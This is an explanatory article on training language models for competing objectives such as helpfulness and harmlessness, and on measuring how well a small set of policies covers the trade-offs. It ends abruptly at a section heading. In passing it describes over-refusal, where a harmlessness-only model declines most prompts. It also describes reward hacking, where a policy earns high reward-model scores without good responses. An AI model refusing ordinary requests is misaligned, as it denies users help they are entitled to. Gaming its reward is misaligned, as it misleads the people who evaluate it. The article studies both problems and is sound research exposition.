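# Covering trade-offs between competing objectives with a finite set of trained policies

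## Objectives, preference weights and the Pareto front

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model towards several goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and humour. Users and applications differ in the balance they want between these goals, and because a balance can shift by any amount, there are infinitely many possible balances. A developer can train, test and serve only a handful of models. The covering problem is to choose those models so that, for any balance somebody asks for, at least one does nearly as well as a model trained for exactly that balance. Most of the vocabulary comes from operations research and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

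Helpfulness and safety can conflict even in ordinary requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a July 4th display, working on a school project or trying to build explosives, and a full answer would help in all three cases. OpenAI remarks that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything", but a refusal here would also deny help to users with harmless purposes.

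In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained something close to that model. They started from a conversational version of Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and trained one copy only to be helpful and another only to be harmless. They trained a third copy for both goals with their own method, GAPO, which rebalances the two during training. The scores below are averages over the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

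| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Both goals (GAPO) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

The harmlessness-only copy refused most prompts, so it scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness. The scoring models that supplied the training signal also graded the results, so the table mostly shows how far each copy moved towards its own target. On a second set of test prompts, which none of the copies had trained on, the helpfulness specialist was no longer the most helpful, scoring 9.44 against the GAPO model's 12.56.

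### From several goals to one number

A policy is a trained model, treated as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. An objective is one quality to maximise, and each objective has its own reward function that scores a response to a prompt. For language models, the reward function is usually a second neural network, called a reward model. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Because only differences matter, the scores have no natural zero.

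Preference weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each objective counts. For example, weights of (0.75, 0.25) on helpfulness and harmlessness make helpfulness count three times as much as harmlessness. In *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that developers might put most weight on safety for a customer service application, while for an educational tool they might put most weight on reasoning and factual accuracy.

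In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. They asked it which animals one can hunt for fun, and its answer changed with the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and others and recommended hunting as a pastime. With equal weights, it gave much the same list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined in a single sentence.

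Linear scalarization turns the several rewards into one by taking their weighted sum. Training on that sum, with one further term, is the standard recipe for a language model with more than one objective. For d objectives, the policy π trained for weights w is the one that maximises

J(π; w) = w₁R₁(π) + w₂R₂(π) + … + w_d R_d(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here Rᵢ(π) is the average score that reward function i gives to the policy's responses, over all prompts and over the randomness in the responses. The reference model π₀ is usually the model from which training started. The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes moving the policy's response distribution away from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets its strength. For a single prompt x, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum over responses y of π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it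 grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model seldom gives.

Suppose the reference model answers a certain prompt half the time and refuses it half the time, while the new policy always refuses. The divergence for that prompt is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.01 the penalty is about 0.007, which is small if rewards run from 0 to 1, but such divergences add up across the many tokens of a long response. The penalty is there because reward models measure quality imperfectly. A policy that drifts far enough from the reference model will produce responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.01, scaled rewards to roughly the range 0 to 1, and saw no significant reward hacking.

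Preference weights mean little until the scale of each reward model's scores is fixed. If one reward model's scores spread twice as widely as another's, its objective has twice the influence at the same weights. With equal weights on the raw scores in the table, the model that refuses most prompts gets 2.92 and the starting model gets 2.06, so the refusing model counts as an improvement.

### Dominance and the front

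Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In the table, the GAPO model dominates the starting model, 7.48 to 2.33 and 7.92 to 1.78, so anyone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to keep the starting model. The GAPO model doesn't dominate either specialist, because each specialist beats it on one score. A policy is Pareto optimal if no achievable policy dominates it, and the reward combinations of all such policies make up the Pareto front. Along the front, no objective can improve without another getting worse.

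If every weight is positive, no policy dominates one that maximises the weighted sum, because a dominating policy would have a higher weighted sum. This argument fails when a weight is zero, as Lee and colleagues note, because the objective with no weight could perhaps improve without worsening the others. Training with a zero weight does nothing to protect the neglected quality, and the refusing model is an example of what can follow.

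A policy trained with a KL penalty can score lower on every reward than a policy that moves further from the reference model, so the argument only rules out better policies that stay at least as close to that model. Lowering β can push the whole front outward, so a measured front is specific to one reference model and one value of β.

Not every pair of objectives has much of a Pareto front. The helpfulness and harmlessness rewards that Gupta and colleagues used are anti-correlated, because harmless responses tend to be uninformative and vice versa. But in a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that their reward models' scores for summary quality and for faithfulness to the original post were almost independent. This left little trade-off between the two objectives, and many of the policies trained for intermediate weights were dominated.

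The weights determine which of several undominated policies is best. On the scores in the table, ignoring the KL penalty, the refusing model has the highest weighted sum when helpfulness carries less than about 0.26 of the weight, the helpfulness specialist when it carries more than about 0.91, and the GAPO model in between. Together the three form a small portfolio, a finite set of policies meant to contain a good option for every set of weights. The portfolio's quality depends on how its best policy for a given weighting, such as (0.6, 0.4), compares with a policy trained specifically for that weighting.

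### Weights before training, or a choice afterwards

If a developer knows the weights in advance, the problem reduces to ordinary training on a single reward, and one training run is enough. Much of the literature covers cases where this is impossible or unwise. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate two of them with a public transport system that has to trade travel time against pollution. In the first, the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes constantly. Replanning every day may take too much computation, so the operator prepares a set of plans that includes an optimal one for every possible price, and looks up the right plan when the price is known.

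The second case is harder because nobody can write the weights down at any stage. For example, a new train line would make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the members of the committee deciding on it have differing agendas. Roijers and colleagues argue that putting a number on the view, such as how far house prices fall when a view disappears, makes people weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. It is better to discard the plans that would not be optimal under any weights and show the committee the rest.

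When the weights are unknown but the objectives are combined in a linear sum, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) sets the goal of finding a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every possible weighting. A portfolio only has to include a nearly optimal policy for each weighting, which allows the set to be small.

Chen and colleagues sort multi-objective deep learning algorithms by whether they produce one balanced solution, a finite set to choose from, or a continuous family that yields a model for any preference weights. For language models, the three categories differ sharply in how many models must be trained. The direct method trains one model for each set of preference weights. Other methods train one specialist model per objective and blend them afterwards. A preference-conditioned policy, such as the one in the hunting example,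 is a single model that takes the preference weights as input.

### Why a finite set, and why a small one

The most obvious reason is training time. Lee and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaMA-2-7B, another open model with seven billion parameters, for each of eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The eleven runs took 101.94 hours on a high-end graphics processor, a little over nine hours each. Their preference-conditioned model took 8.95 hours.

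Portfolios can still be useful when one cheap training run covers the whole range of trade-offs. Such a run saves much of the training expense, but the resulting model has a continuum of behaviours, and a safety team can examine only some of them. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) argue for small sets on several practical grounds. Human review and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) are expensive for every candidate, and separately trained models also have to be stored, served and maintained. Where changing the weights requires no new training, a short list of settings still lets a provider see what the method can do without trying every weighting, and gives users presets to choose from.

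Users need the presets because few of them know which weights match their preferences. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may ask for (0.75, 0.25) and, as Kim and colleagues point out, get a model that behaves quite differently from what they intended. The weights apply to reward scores whose units the user has never seen. With three or four finished models, users can choose by comparing sample answers from each.

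The obvious way to build a finite set is to lay a grid over the weights and train a policy at every point. This is manageable with two objectives, where steps of one tenth give 11 weightings. The same steps give 66 weightings for three objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. In general, d objectives leave d − 1 weights free, so k levels for each give up to k^(d−1) combinations. The weights must sum to one, which rules out many of these, but the number still soon becomes too large to train at every point. Gupta and colleagues describe the growth as exponential and the computation as prohibitive. At nine hours a run, the 286 points for four objectives would take more than 2,500 processor hours, even for a model that is small by current standards. Kim and colleagues laid a finer grid of 14,911 points over four objectives and trained at only 11 or 12 of them.

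### A front shaped like a quarter circle

With an idealised front, we can calculate exactly how much is lost when a policy is missing. Let h be helpfulness and s be harmlessness, each running from 0 to 1, set the KL penalty to zero, and suppose that the front is the quarter circle h² + s² = 1. Each policy on it then corresponds to an angle φ between 0° and 90°, with h = cos φ and s = sin φ. The helpfulness specialist is at 0°, the harmlessness specialist at 90°, and the even compromise at 45°, where both scores are 0.707. A weighted sum can miss the parts of a front that bend inward, but this front bulges outward everywhere.

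Preference weights are also a pair of numbers, so one can draw them as an arrow from the origin. Write |w| for its length, the square root of w₁² + w₂², and ψ for its angle. The policy at φ then has the weighted sum

w₁ cos φ + w₂ sin φ = |w| cos(ψ − φ)

The cosine is largest, at 1, when φ = ψ. The best policy for given weights therefore lies where the arrow meets the circle, and its value is |w|. Any other policy achieves a fraction cos(ψ − φ) of that value.

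For a user with weights (0.75, 0.25), the weight vector has length 0.791 and points at 18.4°. The ideal policy therefore scores 0.949 on helpfulness and 0.316 on harmlessness, which gives this user a weighted score of 0.791. If the developer has trained only the even compromise, at 45°, the user gets 0.707, a loss of 10.6 per cent. The helpfulness specialist, at 0°, would give 0.75, a loss of 5.1 per cent. The specialist serves this user better even though (0.75, 0.25) is exactly halfway between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), because the loss on this front depends on the angle between the user's weights and the policy, and 18.4° is closer to 0° than to 45°.

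A policy 10° away from the ideal loses 1.5 per cent of the best value, one 20° away loses 6 per cent, and one 45° away loses 29 per cent. For small angles the loss grows roughly with the square of the angle, so each trained policy covers a band of neighbouring weights with little loss, and the width of that band determines how many policies a portfolio needs. The portfolio's approximation gap is the largest loss for any user. With the two specialists alone, the gap is 29 per cent, which is the loss for a user who weights both objectives equally. Adding the even compromise halves the largest angle to 22.5° and cuts the gap to 7.6 per cent.

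## How coverage and diversity are measured

On the quarter circle, two policies at 22.5° and 67.5° have a worst loss of 7.6 per cent, the same as three policies made up of the two specialists and the even compromise. Coverage therefore depends on where the policies lie as well as how many there are. Researchers judge it with half a dozen measures, which often rank the same policies differently. Three pairs on the quarter circle show why: one at 22.5° and 67.5°, a closer pair at 31.7° and 58.3°, and the two specialists at 0° and 90°.

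### Hypervolume

The most common measure is hypervolume, the volume of reward space that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. If Y is the set of reward vectors and r is the reference point, then

HV_r(Y) = volume of the union, over all y in Y, of the boxes [r₁, y₁] × … × [r_d, y_d]

With two objectives, each policy contributes a rectangle with opposite corners at the reference point and the policy's scores, and any overlap counts once. For two policies at angles a and 90° − a, with a below 45° and the reference point at the origin, each rectangle has area sin a · cos a, and the two overlap in a square of area sin² a. The hypervolume is therefore 2 sin a cos a − sin² a. It is largest when tan 2a = 2, which puts the policies at 31.7° and 58.3° and gives a hypervolume of 0.618. The pair at 22.5° and 67.5° gets 0.561. The specialists get 0 because each of their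 rectangles has no width or no height.

The approximation gap ranks the pairs differently. With policies at 31.7° and 58.3°, a user who cares only about helpfulness is 31.7° from the nearest one and loses 14.9 per cent, about twice the worst loss with the wider pair. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes hypervolume as biased towards the inner regions of the front. This bias arises because the two scores are multiplied. Near either end of the front one score approaches zero, so the rectangle's area becomes very small however good the other score is.

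Moving the reference point can change which pair has the largest hypervolume. If it moves from the origin to (−r, −r), the hypervolume of a symmetric pair grows by 2r cos a + r². The r² term is the same for every pair, but cos a is larger for pairs nearer the ends of the front. Once r passes about 0.39, the pair at 22.5° and 67.5° overtakes the pair at 31.7° and 58.3°. From (−4, −4), the specialists have the largest hypervolume at 24.00, against 23.95 for the pair at 22.5° and 67.5° and 23.42 for the pair at 31.7° and 58.3°. A distant reference point also makes the hypervolumes similar. These three differ by less than 3 per cent, although the pairs' worst losses range from 7.6 to 29.3 per cent. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so for language models the problem doesn't determine where the reference point should go.

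Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2013) point out in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* that hypervolume is the only common measure that is always higher for a set that dominates another. They add that a given hypervolume does not by itself show how well a set approximates the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that a set with the largest possible hypervolume contains the whole front, except possibly points at the edges. This result is little help with a portfolio of four policies or a half-finished training run.

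### Sparsity and the number of points

Because hypervolume does not reveal holes in a front, many papers also report sparsity. For N points and d objectives,

SP = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ Σᵢ (Sₖ[i] − Sₖ[i+1])²

where Sₖ[i] is the i-th highest score on objective k, k runs over the objectives and i runs from 1 to N − 1. With two objectives this is the average squared distance between neighbouring points on the front. With three or more, the formula sorts each objective separately, so two consecutive scores may belong to policies that are not neighbours at all. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes low sparsity as a sign that the policies are well distributed and offer a diverse range of trade-offs.

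Low sparsity can also mean that the policies are bunched together. Two policies at 44° and 46° have a sparsity of only 0.001, but they leave a worst loss of 28.1 per cent. If the developer adds the two specialists, the worst loss falls to 7.3 per cent and no user is worse off, yet sparsity rises about three-hundredfold, to 0.375. In the extreme case, a front that has collapsed to a single solution also gets a low, apparently favourable value, which is why *LEMUR* (2026) reports hypervolume alongside sparsity.

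Sparsity also depends on the number of points. The two specialists have a sparsity of 2.00. Adding a policy at 1°, a near-copy of the helpfulness specialist, lowers it to 0.98 but helps hardly anyone. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* warns against comparing sets of different sizes for this reason, and notes that an objective with a wider range of scores affects the result more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rescales each objective so that scores on the front run from 0 to 1. This removes sparsity's correlation with hypervolume, but it also stretches every front to the same width, so the policies at 44° and 46° become indistinguishable from the two specialists.

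There is some disagreement about whether higher or lower sparsity is better. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues that, of two sets with about the same hypervolume, the one whose reward vectors lie further apart is better because it gives users more to choose from. For sets of equal size, that usually means higher sparsity. But the guide then describes the sparsity measure, under which lower values are better.

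The choice of measure can decide which method ranks first. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, compared six methods on eight standard tasks with eight random seeds each. Their own method had the best average rank on hypervolume, 1.75, and the runner-up had 3.00. On sparsity, their method tied for third, and C-MORL, which had an average rank of 4.12 on hypervolume, came first. Kubo and colleagues treat hypervolume and expected utility as their primary measures, on the grounds that sparsity measures geometric spacing and not quality. The bunched policies at 44° and 46° support that view, though their method also came first on both primary measures.

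Some papers count the non-dominated points. All three pairs on the quarter circle have a count of two, so the count does not show where the points lie. For a preference-conditioned policy, the count depends mainly on how many weights the researchers try. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) evaluated its models at 501 weightings for two objectives and 351 for three. Because scores vary from run to run, its plots also show a point as non-dominated if it falls short by no more than 3 to 8 per cent. The paper computed hypervolume and sparsity without this tolerance, so the set of points in the plots differs from the set used for those metrics.

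### A wider front with higher sparsity

*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) reports an experiment in which the measures clearly diverge. It builds on CAPQL, an existing method that trains one preference-conditioned policy. In CAPQL, experience collected under one set of weights trains the policy only for those weights. Hindsight preference replay copies the stored experience and relabels it with other weights, either close to the original ones or matched to the rewards the episode earned. This requires no new simulation, because the separate rewards are already recorded and only their weighted sum changes.

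The experiments tested both versions of the method, without and with replay, on six simulated robots. Each robot had two objectives, usually speed and low energy use. Each run lasted 300,000 steps and was repeated with five random seeds. The policies were evaluated on a fixed grid of weights. Expected utility is the average score over this grid, and hypervolume is measured from the reference point (−100, −100). The table gives the averages for each version.

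| Robot | Hypervolume (millions) | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.52 → 9.63 | 323 → 1,613 | 120 → 487 |
| Ant | 3.23 → 4.54 | 1,823 → 2,061 | 266 → 654 |
| Hopper | 4.75 → 7.20 | 2,371 → 2,943 | 85 → 296 |
| Walker | 1.33 → 2.99 | 1,056 → 1,321 | unclear |
| Swimmer | 0.005 → 0.010 | 22.2 → 22.1 | 10.3 → 5.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 8.72 → 5.99 | 1,617 → 1,603 | 416 → 536 |

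For the humanoid, the ant and the hopper, replay produced a larger front and better scores for the average user, but sparsity at least doubled. Judged by sparsity alone, the version without replay would look better on all three. Shianifar and colleagues explain that growing the front and filling it in are different goals when the training budget is fixed. A fixed grid of test weights would also increase sparsity, since roughly the same number of points would be spread over a longer front. The researchers suggest relabelling less towards the end of training to narrow the gaps, but give no figures for how well this works.

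In the half-cheetah results, sparsity rose while hypervolume fell, so higher sparsity isn't evidence of a wider front. For the walker, the study's summary lists sparsity as improved, but its discussion describes a modest loss of density. The hypervolume differences for the hopper (p = 0.07) and the swimmer (p = 0.29) could be due to chance, and the study used only five seeds.

### Distance to a reference front

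If the true front is known, one can measure a portfolio's distance from it directly. A common method averages the distance from each of many points along the true front to the nearest portfolio member. On the quarter circle, the pair at 22.5° and 67.5° does best, with an average distance of 0.196, followed by the closer pair at 0.228 and the specialists at 0.388.

Friedrich and colleagues use a stricter version, the approximation ratio, which is the smallest number δ such that, for every point on the front, some policy in the set comes within a factor δ of it on every objective at once. In their example, a straight front runs from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the set has policies at both ends and at (1.6, 1.4). The worst-covered point is (1.25, 1.75). The policy at (1, 2) falls short of it by a factor of 1.25 on the first objective, and the policy at (1.6, 1.4) falls short by the same factor on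 the second, so the ratio is 1.25.

By this measure, the pair at 31.7° and 58.3° has a ratio of 1.35, which is better than the 1.85 of the pair at 22.5° and 67.5°. The ranking reverses because of users in the middle. A user with equal weights would ideally get 0.707 on both objectives. The policy at 22.5° gives them 0.924 on helpfulness and 0.383 on harmlessness. Their weighted sum falls by only 7.6 per cent, because the extra helpfulness makes up for most of the missing harmlessness. The approximation ratio treats each objective separately, and harmlessness has fallen by almost half. The approximation gap is too lenient a measure if a developer thinks that users who ask for balance should get it.

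Friedrich and colleagues also proved that the set with the highest hypervolume has the best approximation ratio when the front is a straight line or an inward-bending curve of the form f(x) = c/x, provided the set includes both ends of the front. The pair at 31.7° and 58.3° meets neither condition, because the quarter circle bulges outward and the pair leaves out its ends. On the quarter circle, the pair at 35.3° and 54.7° has the best ratio.

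Researchers almost never know the true front for trained models. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* cites this as a reason not to use measures that require the true front, even on simulated robots. Researchers can instead pool the best policies from every method they tried and use those as the reference front, but then missing a region that no method reached doesn't lower any method's score.

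### Expected utility

Expected utility is the average score that users get if each of them picks the best policy in the portfolio P:

EU(P) = average over w of max over π in P of [w₁R₁(π) + … + w_d R_d(π)]

Unlike hypervolume, expected utility needs no reference point, and it directly measures how well the policies serve users on average, but it requires an assumption about which weights users have. If every split between helpfulness and harmlessness is equally common, the pair at 22.5° and 67.5° scores 0.789, the closer pair 0.769 and the specialists 0.750, while a separate policy for every user would score 0.812. If most users want an even balance, the closer pair is better, because a user with equal weights loses 2.7 per cent with it and 7.6 per cent with the wider pair.

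An average can also hide poor results for a minority of users. The pair with the highest expected utility for evenly spread users lies at 18.4° and 71.6°. It scores 0.791, slightly more than the pair at 22.5° and 67.5°, but its worst loss is 10.6 per cent.

With many objectives, the list of test weights becomes very coarse. *C-MORL* (2024) spaces its weights 0.01 apart for two objectives, 0.1 apart for three or four, and 0.5 apart for six or nine. With a spacing of 0.5, every test user either puts all their weight on one objective or splits it equally between two, which gives only 45 test users for nine objectives.

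The formula also assumes that users always find the best policy for them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* disputes this assumption for models that take preference weights as input. A user who enters (0.7, 0.3) gets the model's behaviour for (0.7, 0.3), even if the behaviour for (0.6, 0.4) would have suited them better. Taking the maximum over all the model's behaviours hides that failure. The assumption is more reasonable for a small set of finished models, because users can compare them.

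### The worst-case approximation gap

The approximation gap replaces the average over users with the worst case. Kim and colleagues define it in two ways, using the full training objective J, which includes the KL penalty where there is one:

multiplicative gap = max over w of [1 − (best J in the portfolio) / (best achievable J)]

additive gap = max over w of [(best achievable J) − (best J in the portfolio)]

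The formal guarantee combines a relative error ε with an absolute error δ. A portfolio is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every w, some policy in it achieves at least (1 − ε) times the best achievable value, minus δ.

The multiplicative gap is easy to read as a percentage but depends on where zero lies. If we add 1 to both scores on the quarter circle, the specialists' gap falls from 29.3 to 12.1 per cent, even though the policies haven't changed. If the best achievable value is negative, the percentage has no meaning. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the additive gap, but rescaling them does. Kim and colleagues fix the scale before measuring, but they do so differently across tasks. On two tasks, zero is the lowest average score among a separate group of policies. On HelpSteer, a set of prompts for which they used up to 19 reward dimensions, zero is the starting model's average.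 A 10 per cent gap therefore means losing roughly a tenth of the possible improvement over the starting model on HelpSteer, but not on the other tasks.

The multiplicative and additive versions can also lead to different conclusions about real portfolios. On a task that trades helpfulness against safety, Kim and colleagues compared two policies chosen by their algorithm with two evenly spaced ones. The worst multiplicative gaps were almost equal, at 5.4 and 5.3 per cent, but the worst additive gap was 0.053 for the chosen policies and 0.029 for the evenly spaced ones. Averaged over the test weights, however, the chosen policies lost 0.2 per cent and the evenly spaced ones lost 0.4 per cent.

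The next table collects the measures for the three pairs on the quarter circle.

| Measure | 31.7° and 58.3° | 22.5° and 67.5° | 0° and 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | **0.618** | 0.561 | 0 |
| Hypervolume from (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.719 | **1.735** | 1.250 |
| Hypervolume from (−4, −4) | 23.42 | 23.95 | **24.00** |
| Sparsity (lower is denser) | **0.211** | 0.586 | 2.000 |
| Average distance to the front | 0.228 | **0.196** | 0.388 |
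| Approximation ratio | **1.35** | 1.85 | unbounded |
| Expected utility, evenly spread weights | 0.769 | **0.789** | 0.750 |
| Worst multiplicative gap | 14.9% | **7.6%** | 29.3% |
| Worst additive gap | 0.149 | **0.076** | 0.207 |

The approximation gap is the right measure for a portfolio that has to serve every set of weights. It also takes the most computation, because it compares the portfolio with the best achievable policy for each set of weights, and finding that policy usually requires another training run. If that run falls short of the best policy, the benchmark is too low and the portfolio looks better than it is.

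### Why test weights can miss the worst case

Kim and colleagues therefore take the maximum over a finite set of test weights. They used 20 for brevity and helpfulness, 100 for helpfulness and safety, 200 for a task with three objectives and 50 for one with four. Leaving aside errors in the measured rewards, the result is a lower bound on the true gap. For example, with only the two specialists on the quarter circle, the true gap is 29.3 per cent, which is the loss for a user who weights both objectives equally. If the test weights for helpfulness are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, that equal weighting is not tested, and the largest measured loss is 10.6 per cent.

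The worst case occurs at predictable weights. For a fixed policy, J changes linearly with the weights. The best achievable J at each weighting is the highest of all policies' lines, so it forms a convex (upward-bending) curve. Over the range of weights where one portfolio member is the best choice, the additive gap is this curve minus a straight line, so it is largest at an end of the range. The same holds for the multiplicative gap as long as the best achievable value is positive. The worst-served user therefore either puts all their weight on one objective or is exactly undecided between two portfolio members. With two objectives and K policies, there are at most K + 1 such weightings to check. With more objectives there can be many more, and random test weights will almost never land exactly on them. Kim and colleagues drew 20 of their 50 test weights for four objectives from a distribution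 that favours the edges of the range, which helps find worst cases near those edges.

Their error bars don't account for the weightings they didn't test. They resampled the test weights 5,000 times and reported the average of the worst gap in each resample. Every resample contains only weightings from the original set, and more than a third of the resamples omit the one with the largest gap. The reported worst gap is therefore at or below the largest gap they observed.

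### When the points on a plot are not policies

A plotted front can have more points than there are policies to choose from. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) trained five policies together to maximize hypervolume. They evaluated them with a procedure from an earlier paper, sorting 200 prompts into clusters and scoring each policy on each cluster separately. Each point in their plots is one policy's score on one cluster, and the front runs through the non-dominated points. With ten clusters, five policies would yield fifty points.

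Much of the spread between such points comes from the prompts. Suppose a single policy scores (0.9, 0.3) on one cluster, (0.6, 0.6) on another and (0.3, 0.9) on a third. None of these points dominates another, so they form a front of three points. But a user cannot move along that front by choosing a different policy, because there is only one. Its average over all the prompts is (0.6, 0.6). Mukherjee and colleagues plot a separate front for each of their five policies. These plots can still be used to compare methods, since each method supplied five policies for the same clusters in the two-objective tests. To judge coverage, one would need each policy's average over all the prompts, which gives five points.

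### Similar scores, different answers

Every measure so far uses only a policy's average scores, but policies with the same averages can behave very differently. Suppose a full answer to a risky request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a cautious partial answer scores 0.5 on both. A policy that refuses half the requests at random and fully answers the rest has the same averages as one that always gives the cautious answer. All the measures in the table would count these two policies as the same point, although a safety team would want to know which one it was deploying.

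Two policies can also lie well apart on the front even though a user would get the same solutions from both. On one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a wrong answer scores zero for brevity, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of a 256-token limit that it uses. If two policies solve the same problems by the same method, one in 64 tokens and the other in 128, they score 0.75 and 0.5.

Distances between weights are no better guide to behaviour. Kim and colleagues asked several versions of a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The version with all the weight on safety answered that it was not wrong but that one should consider the ethical implications. The version with equal weights gave nearly the same answer, plus a few garbled tokens. The version with about 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.30 on safety answered that people generally consider it wrong. A portfolio of three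 evenly spaced policies would have included two that responded almost identically to this prompt.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compare sample answers. When a user asked how to reach a celebrity he wanted to be the mother of his child, the more helpful policy offered to try, while the more harmless one asked his age and how long he had been thinking about this. Such examples are easy to understand but few and hand-picked. The answers were also sampled randomly, and two samples from the same policy can differ too. A fair test would compare the differences between policies with those among repeated answers from one policy.

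Neither group quantifies how different the responses are. One candidate measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers already compute against the reference model and could also compute between two policies in a portfolio. It would distinguish the policy that refuses half the time from the one that is always cautious. But it is sensitive to wording as well as meaning, so it would also be large for two policies that give the same advice in different words.

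## Why evenly spaced weights leave gaps

Behaviour can stay the same over a wide range of preference weights and then change abruptly, so evenly spaced weights may not produce an evenly spaced portfolio. An example with a single prompt is enough to show this.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a risky request. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a cautious partial answer scores 0.6 on both. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness, and assume the KL penalty is negligible. The full answer has a weighted score of w, the refusal 1 − w, and the cautious answer 0.6 whatever w is. The best policy always gives the response with the highest weighted score, so it refuses when w is below 0.4, answers cautiously between 0.4 and 0.6, and answers in full above 0.6.

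A developer who trains four policies, at w = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, gets two that refuse and two that answer in full. A user who weights the objectives equally gets 0.5 from any of them, 16.7 per cent less than the 0.6 the cautious answer would give. Three evenly spaced policies would do better, because the middle one, at w = 0.5, gives the cautious answer. Adding a policy to an even grid can therefore make the portfolio worse. Kim and colleagues' rabbit prompt shows similar duplication, with two of three evenly spaced policies answering almost identically.

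The jumps are a general feature of training on weighted sums. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable weighted sum is a piecewise linear function of the weights. The same policy stays optimal within each linear piece, so behaviour changes only where two pieces meet.

If the cautious answer scored only 0.45 on both objectives, no weights would select it, even though neither of the other two responses dominates it. It would be worth 0.45 at any weights, and the better of the other two is always worth at least 0.5.

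### How the KL penalty smooths the jumps

With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises J no longer puts everything on one response. For a single prompt, it gives response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp([w·r₁(y) + (1 − w)·r₂(y)] / β)

where r₁ and r₂ are the response's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of refusals, cautious answers and full answers when the reference model gives the three original responses equally often.

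| Weight on helpfulness | β = 0.01 (refusal / cautious / full) | β = 0.1 (refusal / cautious / full) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| 1/3 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 33 / 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 21 / 58 / 21 |
| 2/3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 2 / 33 / 65 |
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 2 / 98 |

At β = 0.01, the value that Gupta and colleagues used, the policy still changes abruptly, with its share of cautious answers rising from 10 to 90 per cent as w goes from 0.38 to 0.42. At β = 0.1, the four evenly spaced weights give four different policies, and the loss at equal weights, measured on J, falls from about 17 to 8.9 per cent. But the policy trained for equal weights now gives the cautious answer only 58 per cent of the time, and its weighted score is 0.56 instead of 0.6. Part of the portfolio's apparent improvement therefore comes from the stronger penalty making the ideal policy worse.

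Averaging over many prompts also smooths the measured scores, because different prompts switch at different weights. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy problem in which this is easy to calculate. Prompts x and answers y are numbers between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Both rewards curve upwards in y, so for any weights the best answer is either 0 or 1. The best answer switches from 0 to 1 when the weight on the first reward reaches 0.41 for prompts near 0 and 0.19 for prompts near 1. Average scores therefore change gradually between those two weights and stay constant outside them. Of the five evenly spaced weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, only 0.25 falls in that range. Training at 0 produces a policy that always answers 0, and training at 0.5 or above produces one that always answers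 1.

### Uneven steps on a smooth front

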